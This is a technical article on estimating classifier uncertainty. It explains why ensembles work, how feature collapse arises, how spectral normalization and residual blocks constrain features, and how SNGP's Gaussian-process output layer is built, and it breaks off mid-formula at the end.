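# Distance-aware uncertainty from a single neural network as an alternative to deep ensembles

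## What an ensemble measures and what distance awareness means

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning assigns each prediction of a neural network a number that indicates how far to trust it. The most common setting is classification, where a network takes an input such as a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The largest of those probabilities, called the network's confidence, is an unreliable guide when an input fits none of the classes. A network that classifies digits has to divide its probability among the ten digits even when the image shows a letter, and it may well put 99% on one of them. A hospital that uses a classifier needs a signal that identifies such inputs, so that a doctor can take over.

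The standard way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks of the same design trained from different random starts. The compute it needs grows with the number of networks. Distance-aware methods aim to get a comparable uncertainty estimate from one network by making its uncertainty grow as an input moves away from the training data. The two approaches measure different things, so a fair comparison has to start with what each one measures.

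### Kinds of uncertainty and how to score them

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, make the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance about the right model. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same sort will not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A digit written halfway between a 4 and a 9 produces aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, created Dirty-MNIST by adding digits like this, with several plausible labels, to the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. A handwriting style missing from the training set produces epistemic uncertainty, which falls when the model is retrained with examples of that style. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that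 the distinction is partly a convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the measurements available.

Inputs can also differ from the training data in two ways. Under dataset shift, the labels still apply, as when a cat is photographed in fog, and a good classifier's confidence should fall in line with its accuracy. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data and often belongs to none of the known classes, so it is useful to flag it. OOD inputs are "near" if they resemble the known classes and "far" if they do not. For a network trained only on dog breeds, a wolf is near and a close-up of woven cloth is far.

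Expected calibration error (ECE), a common score in the literature, measures the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy across groups of predictions, weighted by group size. If a classifier makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and makes 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%), the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful classifier, since one that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. The score also depends on how one groups the predictions.

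AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score detects OOD inputs. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. If two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AUROC even when its stated probabilities are very inaccurate.

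### From several networks to one number

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the method still in use. M networks are each trained on the whole training set, with different random initial weights and a different random ordering of the data, and their class probabilities are averaged. The paper recommends M = 5. In its experiments, giving each network a different random resample of the data, as older ensemble methods do, made results worse. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, averaging five networks cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and averaging ten reduced it only to 18.7%.

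The members' probabilities yield two measures of uncertainty, both built on entropy. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. For two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit at 50/50. Write pₘ for the probabilities from member m and p̄ for their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + mutual information.

The predictive entropy represents total uncertainty, and the mean entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part. The difference between them, the mutual information, represents the epistemic part. It measures how much the members disagree, and equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another) of each member's prediction from the ensemble average.

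| Probability of class A from each member | Average | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mean member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In the first row both networks are uncertain, as they should be for the scrawl between 4 and 9. In the second row each is nearly certain but they disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Predictive entropy is 1 bit in both rows, so it cannot distinguish them. In the third row the networks are confident and agree, so both measures are near zero, which is worrying if the input is unfamiliar. How often that happens in practice is an empirical question.

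Ensemble members do often disagree on inputs unlike the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on a one-dimensional toy problem with a gap in the data. Inside the gap, a single network's entropy could be low or high depending on its random initialization, while the mutual information of the five was high there and low in ambiguous regions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained on digits and tested on letters. Predictive entropy on the letters rose as they added members, and the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. In *probly*, a software library and benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Deep ensembles were still clearly better than a single ordinary network at detecting far-OOD images, but the single network was highly competitive at abstaining on likely errors among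 familiar images.

To find out where the disagreement comes from, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, reweighted the training data at random many times, trained an ensemble on each version, and split the total mutual information into a part due to the choice of data and a part due to the randomness of training. On three image tasks and one text task, the data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times the size of the training part. An ordinary deep ensemble, whose members all share the same data, captured 83 to 94% of the training part. Ensembles thus capture most of the epistemic uncertainty as this estimator defines it, though the supporting theory assumes large samples and a correctly specified model, and the second assumption is doubtful for deep networks. Members tend to diverge where data are missing, but the estimator has no distance term that makes them do so.

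Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, criticize mutual information even as a measure of ignorance, because it is not highest when the learner knows nothing. If every probability of class A from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. If only 0 and 1 are plausible, and equally so, it is a full bit, although the learner has ruled out nearly all the possible values. An ensemble of five or ten members also samples the range of possible models thinly.

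A more important objection for the comparison with distance-aware methods is that detecting OOD inputs is different from estimating reducible error. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that for an ideal Bayesian model, mutual information equals the expected regret, meaning the loss in excess of the best possible predictor's. The best possible score for OOD detection is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x) of how probable an input is under the unfamiliar source and under the familiar one, which does not depend on the classifier's loss. When they ranked fourteen methods on photographs with many human labels each, the order by regret looked largely unlike the order by OOD detection. A high AUROC therefore shows that a score detects unfamiliar inputs, but it is weak evidence that the score estimates reducible error. Distance is the natural tool for detecting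 unfamiliar inputs, because if OOD inputs could come from anywhere with equal probability, the best score would be high wherever training data are rare.

### Why ordinary confidence ignores distance

A classifier consists of a feature extractor and an output layer. The feature extractor, h, is all the layers before the last, and it turns an input x into a vector of features, h(x). An ordinary output layer multiplies the features by one weight vector per class to get a score (a logit) for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Confidence depends on the gaps between logits, which depend on where the features lie relative to the decision boundaries, the surfaces where two classes have equal logits.

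Suppose a classifier has a single feature z, with the training examples of class A at z = 1, those of class B at z = −1, and a logit gap of 3z. The probability of A is 0.95 at z = 1 and 0.50 at z = 0, which is on the boundary and one unit from the nearest data. The classifier assigns the highest probability, above 0.9999999, at z = 10, even though this point is nine units from the nearest training example and the data are least informative there.

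Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that whole networks behave this way. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero, divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. Almost any straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit gaps grow in proportion to distance, and the confidence in one class tends to 1. The proof assumes only the mild condition that no region gives two classes identical weights. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common fix for overconfidence, only makes the effect occur farther out. The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded and an input cannot move outward forever. The paper also shows that if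 each logit is a weighted sum of terms that fade with distance from the training points, all logits go to zero far away and the class probabilities become nearly equal.

### Distance awareness and the Gaussian process

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, turned this wish into a definition. A model is distance aware if some summary u(x) of its predictive distribution, such as entropy or variance, satisfies

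u(x) = v(d(x, X)),

where X is the domain of the training data, d(x, X) is the average distance from x to points drawn from it, and v is a monotonic function (an increasing one, if u is to express uncertainty). The distance must suit the material. For sentences it should reflect meaning, and not the number of words one would have to change.

They argue for this property by considering the worst case, in which inputs outside the training domain could have any labels. The prediction that minimises the worst-case loss for an input x is a weighted average of the learned probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes, where the weight on the learned probabilities is the chance that x belongs to the training domain. A model can compute this average only if it has some measure of whether x belongs, and distance provides one. They acknowledge that the worst case is a pessimistic assumption.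 For example, a classifier that has learned "truck" and is given a pickup truck would do better to lean towards "truck" than to spread its probability evenly.

The textbook model with this behaviour is the Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, the function's value at every input is uncertain, with variance 1 in the simplest version. A kernel gives the correlation between the values at two inputs, and the usual choice, the radial basis function kernel exp(−d²/2), makes it depend only on the distance d between them. Values at neighbouring inputs move together and values at distant inputs are almost independent. A training example therefore pins the function down in its own neighbourhood and leaves it free elsewhere. The variance that remains at a new input is

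1 − kᵀVk,

where the vector k lists the kernel values between the new input and each training example, and the matrix V depends only on the training data. With a single noise-free example V is 1, and the variance is 1 − exp(−d²/2)² = 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. Beyond that it is practically flat, so the GP separates near from far but hardly far from farther, and the scale of the kernel decides where "far" begins.

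With noise-free examples at z = 1 and z = −1, as in the one-feature classifier above, the variance is 0.35 at z = 0 and 1.00 at z = 10. The ordinary output layer instead gave higher uncertainty at z = 0 than at z = 10.

The GP fits the idea of the definition better than its wording. If the training data form two tight clusters at −10 and 10, the points 0 and 10 both have an average distance of 10 to the data, yet the GP's variance is close to 1 at the first point and close to 0 at the second. These variances are sensible, and they come from the distance to the nearest examples, so "distance from the training data" is best read as distance to the nearest examples.

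A GP on raw pixels would be a poor image classifier because pixel distance is only weakly related to content. Shifting a photograph slightly to one side may change every pixel. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the neural network and impose two requirements on it. The feature extractor must preserve meaningful distances, so that inputs that differ in important ways have different features, and the output layer must base its uncertainty on distance in feature space, as a GP does. If the extractor maps an unfamiliar input onto the features of a familiar one, a fault known as feature collapse, no output layer can tell the two apart. Their toy example, two interleaved crescents of points with a separate OOD cluster, shows that both requirements are needed. A constrained extractor with an ordinary output layer stayed confident far from the crescents, and a GP layer on an unconstrained extractor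 stayed confident near the OOD cluster. Confidence decreased away from the training data only when they combined the constraint with the GP layer.

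## Making the features preserve distance from the training data

Training a network to classify does not penalize it for discarding information that doesn't help separate the classes. This can lead to feature collapse, even in a classifier with excellent accuracy. Distance-aware methods therefore constrain the feature extractor during training so that inputs that are far apart remain reasonably far apart as features.

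### Why classifiers discard information

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gave feature collapse its name and introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which scores an input by its features' distance to learned class centres. The paper illustrates the problem with a toy task whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional noise. The best classifier ignores x₂, so a feature extractor can drop it without losing accuracy. The input (1, 1000) then has the same features as (1, 0), although its x₂ is a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

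Whether the network should flag that input depends on what x₂ measures. A doctor would want to know about an unusual value if x₂ is a patient's test result, but the network should ignore x₂ if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet. The labels can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the same classifier is best in both. Any method that prevents collapse therefore has to assume which changes in the input are important, and it may lower accuracy if it makes the network represent changes that are irrelevant to the task.

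The usual demonstration of feature collapse uses two moons, a dataset of two interleaved crescents. A network can separate the crescents almost perfectly by computing little more than one number, roughly how far a point lies to one side of the boundary. A point in a crescent and a point far away in empty space can have the same number, and therefore the same features. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks on this dataset, one with an extra layer designed to prevent collapse. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but in a two-dimensional projection of the features, the classes overlapped only for the standard network. The projection compares two familiar classes, so it is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar inputs, but it does show that you cannot tell from test accuracy how much information a network has discarded.

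In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained networks on two round clusters of points, then passed a regular grid of unrelated points through the feature extractor. An unconstrained extractor squeezed the whole grid onto a single line and placed a marked point from a region with no training data among the features of one class. A constrained extractor roughly preserved the grid's original arrangement.

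The same paper shows that a GP output layer can make collapse worse if it is trained together with the features. The GP training objective includes a complexity penalty, the log determinant of the matrix of kernel values between training examples, with the noise variance added to the diagonal. For two examples with kernel value k and noise variance 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − k², which is 1.02 when their features are far apart and 0.02 when they coincide. Moving features closer together therefore improves the objective, as long as it does not worsen the fit to the labels.

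Neural collapse is different from feature collapse, despite the similar name. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a pattern that appears late in training, when the training error has stopped falling but the loss has not. The features of each class bunch tightly around the class mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and the output layer ends up picking the class with the nearest mean. Feature collapse can involve any clearly different inputs, including unfamiliar ones, rather than only training examples of the same class. A network could map all its dogs to nearly one point and still map a wolf somewhere else, in which case a distance-based score would work very well. But the two are related, because a network that no longer responds to differences between dogs may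 also miss those between a dog and a wolf.

### Limits on shrinking and stretching

The standard remedy is to require that the feature extractor h satisfy a bi-Lipschitz constraint. For every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′),

where d is a distance between inputs, ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance between features, and 0 < L₁ < L₂. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, two inputs that are 4 units apart must have features between 2 and 8 units apart.

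The lower limit prevents feature collapse, so the output layer can base its uncertainty on feature distance. A GP with one training example is almost fully uncertain at a feature distance of 3. If L₁ = 0.5, any input at least 6 units from that example would be at least 3 units from it in feature space, so the GP's uncertainty would be high.

The upper limit prevents a trivial change, such as faint pixel noise, from moving the features a long way. Without it, a new photograph of a familiar kind of object could land far from the training data, and the network could neither classify it reliably nor recognise it as familiar. An upper limit alone is not enough, because a function that returns the same features for every input would satisfy it.

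### DUQ's gradient penalty

DUQ gives each class c a score K_c(x), which is close to 1 when the features of x lie near that class's centre and close to 0 when they lie far from it. To its classification loss it adds the term

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)².

Here ∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x) is the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The length of the gradient is the rate at which the sum changes as the input moves in the direction of steepest change. The penalty is zero if the length is 1 and 9λ if the length is 2. If the sum does not change with the input, the length is 0 and the penalty is λ.

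The penalty is two-sided, meaning it increases when the gradient is either too short or too long. A one-sided version, λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1), penalizes only long gradients, so it enforces smoothness but not sensitivity. On the two moons dataset, DUQ's uncertainty with the one-sided penalty stayed low in places far from either crescent, as it did with no penalty. With the two-sided penalty, uncertainty was low only near the data.

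Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of this success is speculative. The penalty applies to the gradient of a single number, the sum of the scores, so it constrains the response in only one direction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which leaves 3,071 perpendicular directions in which the sum might not change at all. Training also applies the penalty only at the training inputs, while collapse is mainly a problem away from them. The researchers tried to penalise the gradients of the features themselves, which would cover more directions. However, the exact calculation takes a lot of computation, and a random estimate that takes less worked on two moons but not on larger datasets.

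The penalty is also soft, so training can trade a higher penalty for a lower classification loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty could make training deep residual networks unstable, and that it constrained the network too much on CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred classes.

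### Spectral normalization

Most later methods, including the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), use spectral normalization, which acts directly on the weights. Liu and colleagues built SNGP to satisfy their two requirements for distance awareness. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function such as ReLU. Adding the constant vector does not change distances, and ReLU cannot increase them, so the layer can stretch a distance by at most a factor equal to the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. Spectral normalization keeps this value below a chosen bound c.

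Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method estimates the largest one by power iteration:

1. Keep a vector v for each layer, random at the start of training.
2. Replace v by WᵀWv and rescale it to length 1. This multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction that W stretches most comes to dominate.
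3. Take the length of Wv as the estimate λ̂ of the spectral norm.
4. If λ̂ is greater than c, replace W by (c/λ̂)W. Otherwise leave W unchanged.

Suppose W multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 1, and v starts halfway between the two directions. The estimate starts at 2.24 and rises to 2.98 after one iteration and 3.00 after two. With c = 0.9, the rescaling multiplies the whole matrix by 0.3, so its singular values become 0.9 and 0.3. With c = 6, the matrix is unchanged. One iteration per training step is usually enough, because each step starts from the previous step's v and the weights change only slightly between steps.

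### What residual blocks add

Spectral normalization by itself provides only an upper limit, and reducing every weight matrix to zero would satisfy it. The lower limit comes from the architecture. In a residual network, each block adds a learned function g to its own input, so that the output is x + g(x). Suppose that g has Lipschitz constant α, which means that it never makes the distance between two inputs more than α times as large. The two copies of x preserve the original distance, and the two values of g can cancel at most a fraction α of it. Hence

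(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

After n blocks the overall factor lies between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. The lower limit is positive only if α is below 1. At α = 1 a block could learn g(x) = −x, which would make its output zero for every input.

| α | Smallest possible factor after 10 blocks | Largest possible factor after 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
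| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

For α = 0.5 this guarantee is weak, because two equally distant pairs of inputs could have feature distances that differ by a factor of about 59,000. An input 100 units from a lone training example could have features only 0.1 units from that example's, and the GP would then give the input a variance of 0.01, which is almost complete certainty. These worst cases would require all ten blocks to shrink the same difference as much as they can. A trained network may preserve distances far better, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

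### Where the guarantee lapses

Even this weak guarantee does not cover the networks people use. The residual-block result assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, but image classifiers reduce the dimension drastically. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from a space to one of lower dimension can be bi-Lipschitz.

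They also describe how to find pairs of inputs that collapse. A common network for CIFAR-10 turns the 3,072 numbers of an image into 640 features. At any image, there are therefore at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small step of length ε changes the features only by an amount proportional to ε². Such steps can be repeated until they add up to a fixed distance C, always in a direction that does not lead back. The image then moves a long way, but the features change only by an amount proportional to Cε, which can be made as small as one likes by taking shorter steps. The construction does not ensure that the final image looks natural, so the proof does not show how often collapse affects the inputs that a deployed system would meet.

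The bound c is also often greater than 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3 in their 2021 model, and Hofman and colleagues used 6 for SNGP in their November 2026 benchmark. Because c applies to each weight matrix separately, a block with two such layers can have a Lipschitz constant of up to c², which is 36 for c = 6. The bound then no longer prevents the learned function from cancelling the block's input.

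For convolutions, which make up most of an image network, the normalization is usually approximate. The 2021 paper notes that standard power iteration is exact only for fully connected layers and for convolutions that process one pixel at a time. For larger convolutions, the paper uses an approximation that can underestimate the spectral norm, so the true value may exceed c.

Batch normalization, a common type of layer, can also stretch distances. It divides each channel of its input by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale, so it stretches distances tenfold along a channel with standard deviation 0.1 and scale 1. It can even undo spectral normalization completely. When a convolution's weights shrink to 0.3 of their size, the standard deviations of its outputs shrink by the same factor, and a batch normalization layer directly after it cancels the reduction.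 In ordinary trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues measured stretching factors of up to about 12, and 95% of the channels had a factor above 1. SNGP applies spectral normalization only to the convolutions. The 2021 model also limits the scales in the batch normalization layers, which restores an upper limit on how much the whole network can stretch distances, but not a lower one.

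Smith and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the constraint might still help. Layers that reduce an image's resolution are equivalent to an ordinary operation followed by discarding pixels at regular intervals, which destroys fine detail and keeps coarse structure. They prove that a residual block with α below 1 keeps a positive lower limit on the distance between blurred versions of two images, provided that the images differ mainly in their coarse structure. Coarse differences can then survive the loss of resolution. For this to hold through a whole network, the difference must remain mainly coarse at every layer before a reduction in resolution, which they have not proved and doubt anyone could prove without further assumptions. In their experiments, the broader conclusion appeared to hold when they relaxed some of the conditions. The theorem does not cover an unfamiliar image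 that differs from a familiar one only in fine texture.

### The case for approximate preservation

Liu and colleagues accept most of this, calling strict preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable". It is impossible because the network reduces the dimension of its input, and likely undesirable because a very small α forces each block to return almost exactly its input, which leaves the network little room to learn. They point to earlier results showing that distances can be approximately preserved even when the dimension is greatly reduced. These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because the theorem covers every possible pair of inputs, while a classifier needs to behave reasonably only on the pairs that arise in practice. Liu and colleagues tune c on validation data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

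A tight constraint reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Franchi and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they enforced a Lipschitz constraint on an ordinary classifier. But in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 76.8% to 58.4% on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

Approximate preservation is thus a sensible aim, but when c is above 1 the design no longer guarantees it, so one has to measure it in each trained network. Descriptions of the method do not always make this clear. In their July 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg still state without qualification that spectral normalization makes the features approximately distance-preserving. Better preservation also does not always bring better uncertainty estimates. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement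 with Posterior Risk* (2026) found that spectral normalization in ensembles increased distance preservation without improving the uncertainty estimates.

### Which distance to preserve

Spectral normalization controls straight-line distance, which for an image measures differences in pixel values rather than content. In a 32-by-32 colour image with values from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image 5.5 units. Changing every value in a 6-by-6 patch by 0.5, which could erase a small object, moves it only 5.2 units. An extractor that preserved pixel distance would therefore place the brightened image slightly farther from the original than the image with the object erased.

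Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a stronger bi-Lipschitz constraint did not reliably give better uncertainty estimates, and they suspect that this mismatch is the reason. The explanation is plausible but untested. Architecture can reduce the mismatch when designers know in advance which changes are irrelevant. For instance, convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, which makes it easier for them to ignore where an object is in the picture.

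Franchi and colleagues object to the constraint on different grounds, and Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, repeat the objection as a theorem. If X is a random vector whose entries are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², and f is a single feature with Lipschitz constant K, then

P(|f(X) − E f(X)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2K²σ²)).

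With σ = 1 and t = 3, this limits the probability to 2.2% for K = 1 and to 0.000003% for K = 0.5. A small Lipschitz constant therefore concentrates the features around their mean, which both papers interpret as a form of collapse.

The inequality is correct, but it is a weak objection to the bi-Lipschitz approach. It involves only the upper limit, and a lower limit would keep different inputs apart however small the upper limit was. Halving all features would also halve K, but it would leave their relative positions unchanged, and a GP could compensate by adjusting its kernel's scale. In a residual network, the small constant applies only to the learned function g in each block, and the extractor as a whole may stretch distances by up to (1 + α)ⁿ, which is 58 in the example above. The objection is stronger against a network with an upper limit and no residual connections.

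Both papers drop the constraint on the extractor. They insert a layer that compares the features with learned reference vectors (prototypes), and add loss terms that push the prototypes apart and make each input draw on several of them. This works with any architecture and may encourage the extractor to keep more information, because the extractor and prototypes are trained together. However, it sets no lower limit on the distance between the features of different inputs, and Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that familiar and unfamiliar inputs will have different features.

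### Other ways to keep features informative

Another option is to make the network retain information about its input without specifying any distance. Postels and colleagues compare several ways to do this.

Reconstruction adds a second network, a decoder, that learns to rebuild the input from the features during training. In the toy task, the decoder could not rebuild x₂ if the features had discarded it, so the extractor has to keep it. The technique works with any architecture, but it is only a heuristic for preserving information. Franchi and colleagues warn that with high-resolution images the network may use its capacity on unimportant details.

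Contrastive training teaches the network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image, such as one cropped and one recoloured, while separating them from other images. The network therefore has to retain whatever distinguishes one image from another. It also learns to ignore the kinds of changes the alterations make, so choosing the alterations is much like choosing a distance. The alterations must suit the task, and the method needs large batches of images, so training takes a lot of compute.

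Invertible networks keep all the information in their input, which can be recovered exactly from the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues got good results with one on the two moons dataset, but they could not achieve both high accuracy and good uncertainty estimates on larger images. Such networks also need a lot of memory because they never reduce the dimension. Invertibility does not by itself preserve distance. For example, a function that divides its input by a million is invertible, but it maps all ordinary inputs to nearly the same point. A residual network is both invertible and bi-Lipschitz if all its blocks have α below 1 and it never reduces the dimension.

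Postels and colleagues point out that a GP with the usual kernel relies on distances between features being meaningful, so it is a poor match for features that are only informative. Such features suit methods that model the density of the training data in feature space, but very strong regularization may give these methods the known weaknesses of density models fitted directly to images.

Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid retraining. They reason that an ordinary network may discard information only in its later layers, so an earlier layer may still have usable features. For each layer, they divide the variance of the features within classes by their total variance and treat a ratio below 0.2 as a sign of collapse. Among the layers above that threshold, they choose the one where assigning each input to the nearest class mean is most accurate. They then compress that layer's output and fit a distance-aware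 model to it. With this method, VGG16, an older network without residual connections, performed as well as a residual network trained with spectral normalization. The ratio is only a proxy because it measures the spread of familiar examples and does not directly measure where unfamiliar inputs will land.

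## Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process

SNGP replaces the ordinary output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, trained together with the rest of the network, so that its uncertainty depends on distance in feature space. The argument for such a layer starts from the problem of choosing the best prediction for an input outside the training domain, where the data give no information about the labels.

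### The worst-case argument

Suppose that a classifier assigns probabilities for such an input, and the true label is then whichever class makes the loss largest. The log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the true label, so the worst case is the class with the lowest probability. A classifier that gives ten classes 10% each has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, whichever class is correct. One that puts 99% on a single class and divides the rest equally can have a loss of 6.80. Only equal probabilities minimize the worst-case loss, because any unequal prediction gives some class less than 10% and so can have a loss above 2.30.

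Liu and colleagues prove this for a family of losses called Bregman scores, which includes the log loss and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label). The result does not hold for ECE, because many different predictions can minimise it. For K classes, the full solution is the weighted average of learned and equal probabilities introduced earlier:

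p(y|x) = P(x inside) · p_learned(y|x) + P(x outside) · 1/K.

With ten classes, a learned probability of 0.95 and a 20% chance that the input is inside the training domain, the predicted probability is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27, where 0.1 is the uniform probability for each class.

The proof minimises the loss separately inside and outside the domain, which works only if the classifier can determine where each input lies. Otherwise, the weighted average is no longer the worst-case optimum. Suppose there are two classes, the learned probability of class A is 0.95, and the input has an even chance of being inside the domain. The formula gives A a probability of 0.725. In the worst case, every outside input belongs to class B, and the expected log loss is 0.83, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The classifier still needs to determine whether an input is inside, but when this is uncertain,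 the formula is a sensible compromise rather than a proven optimum.

The argument also moves informally from "inside the domain" to distance. Distance is a natural way to estimate the chance that an input is inside the domain, but the argument does not show that it is the only way. A density model could also estimate this chance, as could a second classifier trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

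The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that nature is an adversary. Liu and colleagues give an example where it fits, in which a cancer model is given a type of cancer that needs a completely different treatment from the one it predicts. But OOD classes often resemble known ones, as in the pickup truck example, and under dataset shift the old labels still apply. If a classifier labels 80% of foggy photographs correctly, giving its chosen class a probability of 80% and dividing the rest equally among nine others produces an average log loss of 0.94, compared with 2.30 for equal probabilities. The argument also assumes that every input has a correct label on the list. When a dog classifier gets a picture of woven cloth, no label is correct, and equal probabilities are only a convention for signalling this.

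The argument therefore matters most when a confident mistake does far more harm than an unnecessary referral. Liu and colleagues consider distance from the decision boundary a suitable measure when the test inputs come from the same source as the training data and the aim is to find ambiguous inputs.

### Making a Gaussian process trainable

An exact GP is impractical as the last layer of a large classifier. It requires inverting an N-by-N matrix of kernel values for N training examples, which takes on the order of N³ operations. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and must be recomputed whenever training changes the features. The GP's posterior also has no closed form when the targets are class labels. SNGP uses an established approximation for each problem.

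The kernel on features is σ² exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between h(x) and h(x′) and σ is the amplitude, which sets how large the function's values can be. SNGP approximates it with D random Fourier features:

φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(W h(x) + b).

W is a matrix of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, b is a vector of random angles between 0 and 2π, and the cosine applies to each entry separately. SNGP draws W and b once and never trains them.

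A standard identity explains why this works. If a and a′ are matching entries of W h(x) and W h(x′), and b is the random angle for that entry, then

2 cos(a + b) cos(a′ + b) = cos(a − a′) + cos(a + a′ + 2b).

Averaging over the random angle removes the last term, and averaging cos(a − a′) over the random weights gives exactly exp(−d²/2). The product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) therefore estimates the kernel from D random samples. For two distant inputs, whose true kernel value is almost zero, the typical error is about σ²/√D, or 0.03 with D = 1,024 and σ = 1.

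The logit for class k is then

g_k(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ_k,

where the output weights β_k are the only trainable part of the head. A GP with this approximate kernel is the same thing as this linear formula with a normal prior on the weights. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so for fixed weights the logits stay bounded however far an input moves. That alone rules out the unlimited growth in logit gaps that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

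The trained weights give one best guess for each logit. For the variance, SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, which describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights by a normal distribution centred on their trained values. The distribution is narrow in directions where a change would quickly worsen the fit and wide in the others. With two classes, the inverse of its covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, is

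Σ̂⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training examples, pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i, and I is the identity matrix. The ridge penalty τ is the precision before any data arrive. (Liu and colleagues call τ a prior variance, but in this formula a larger τ gives a smaller variance.) The variance of the logit at a new input is

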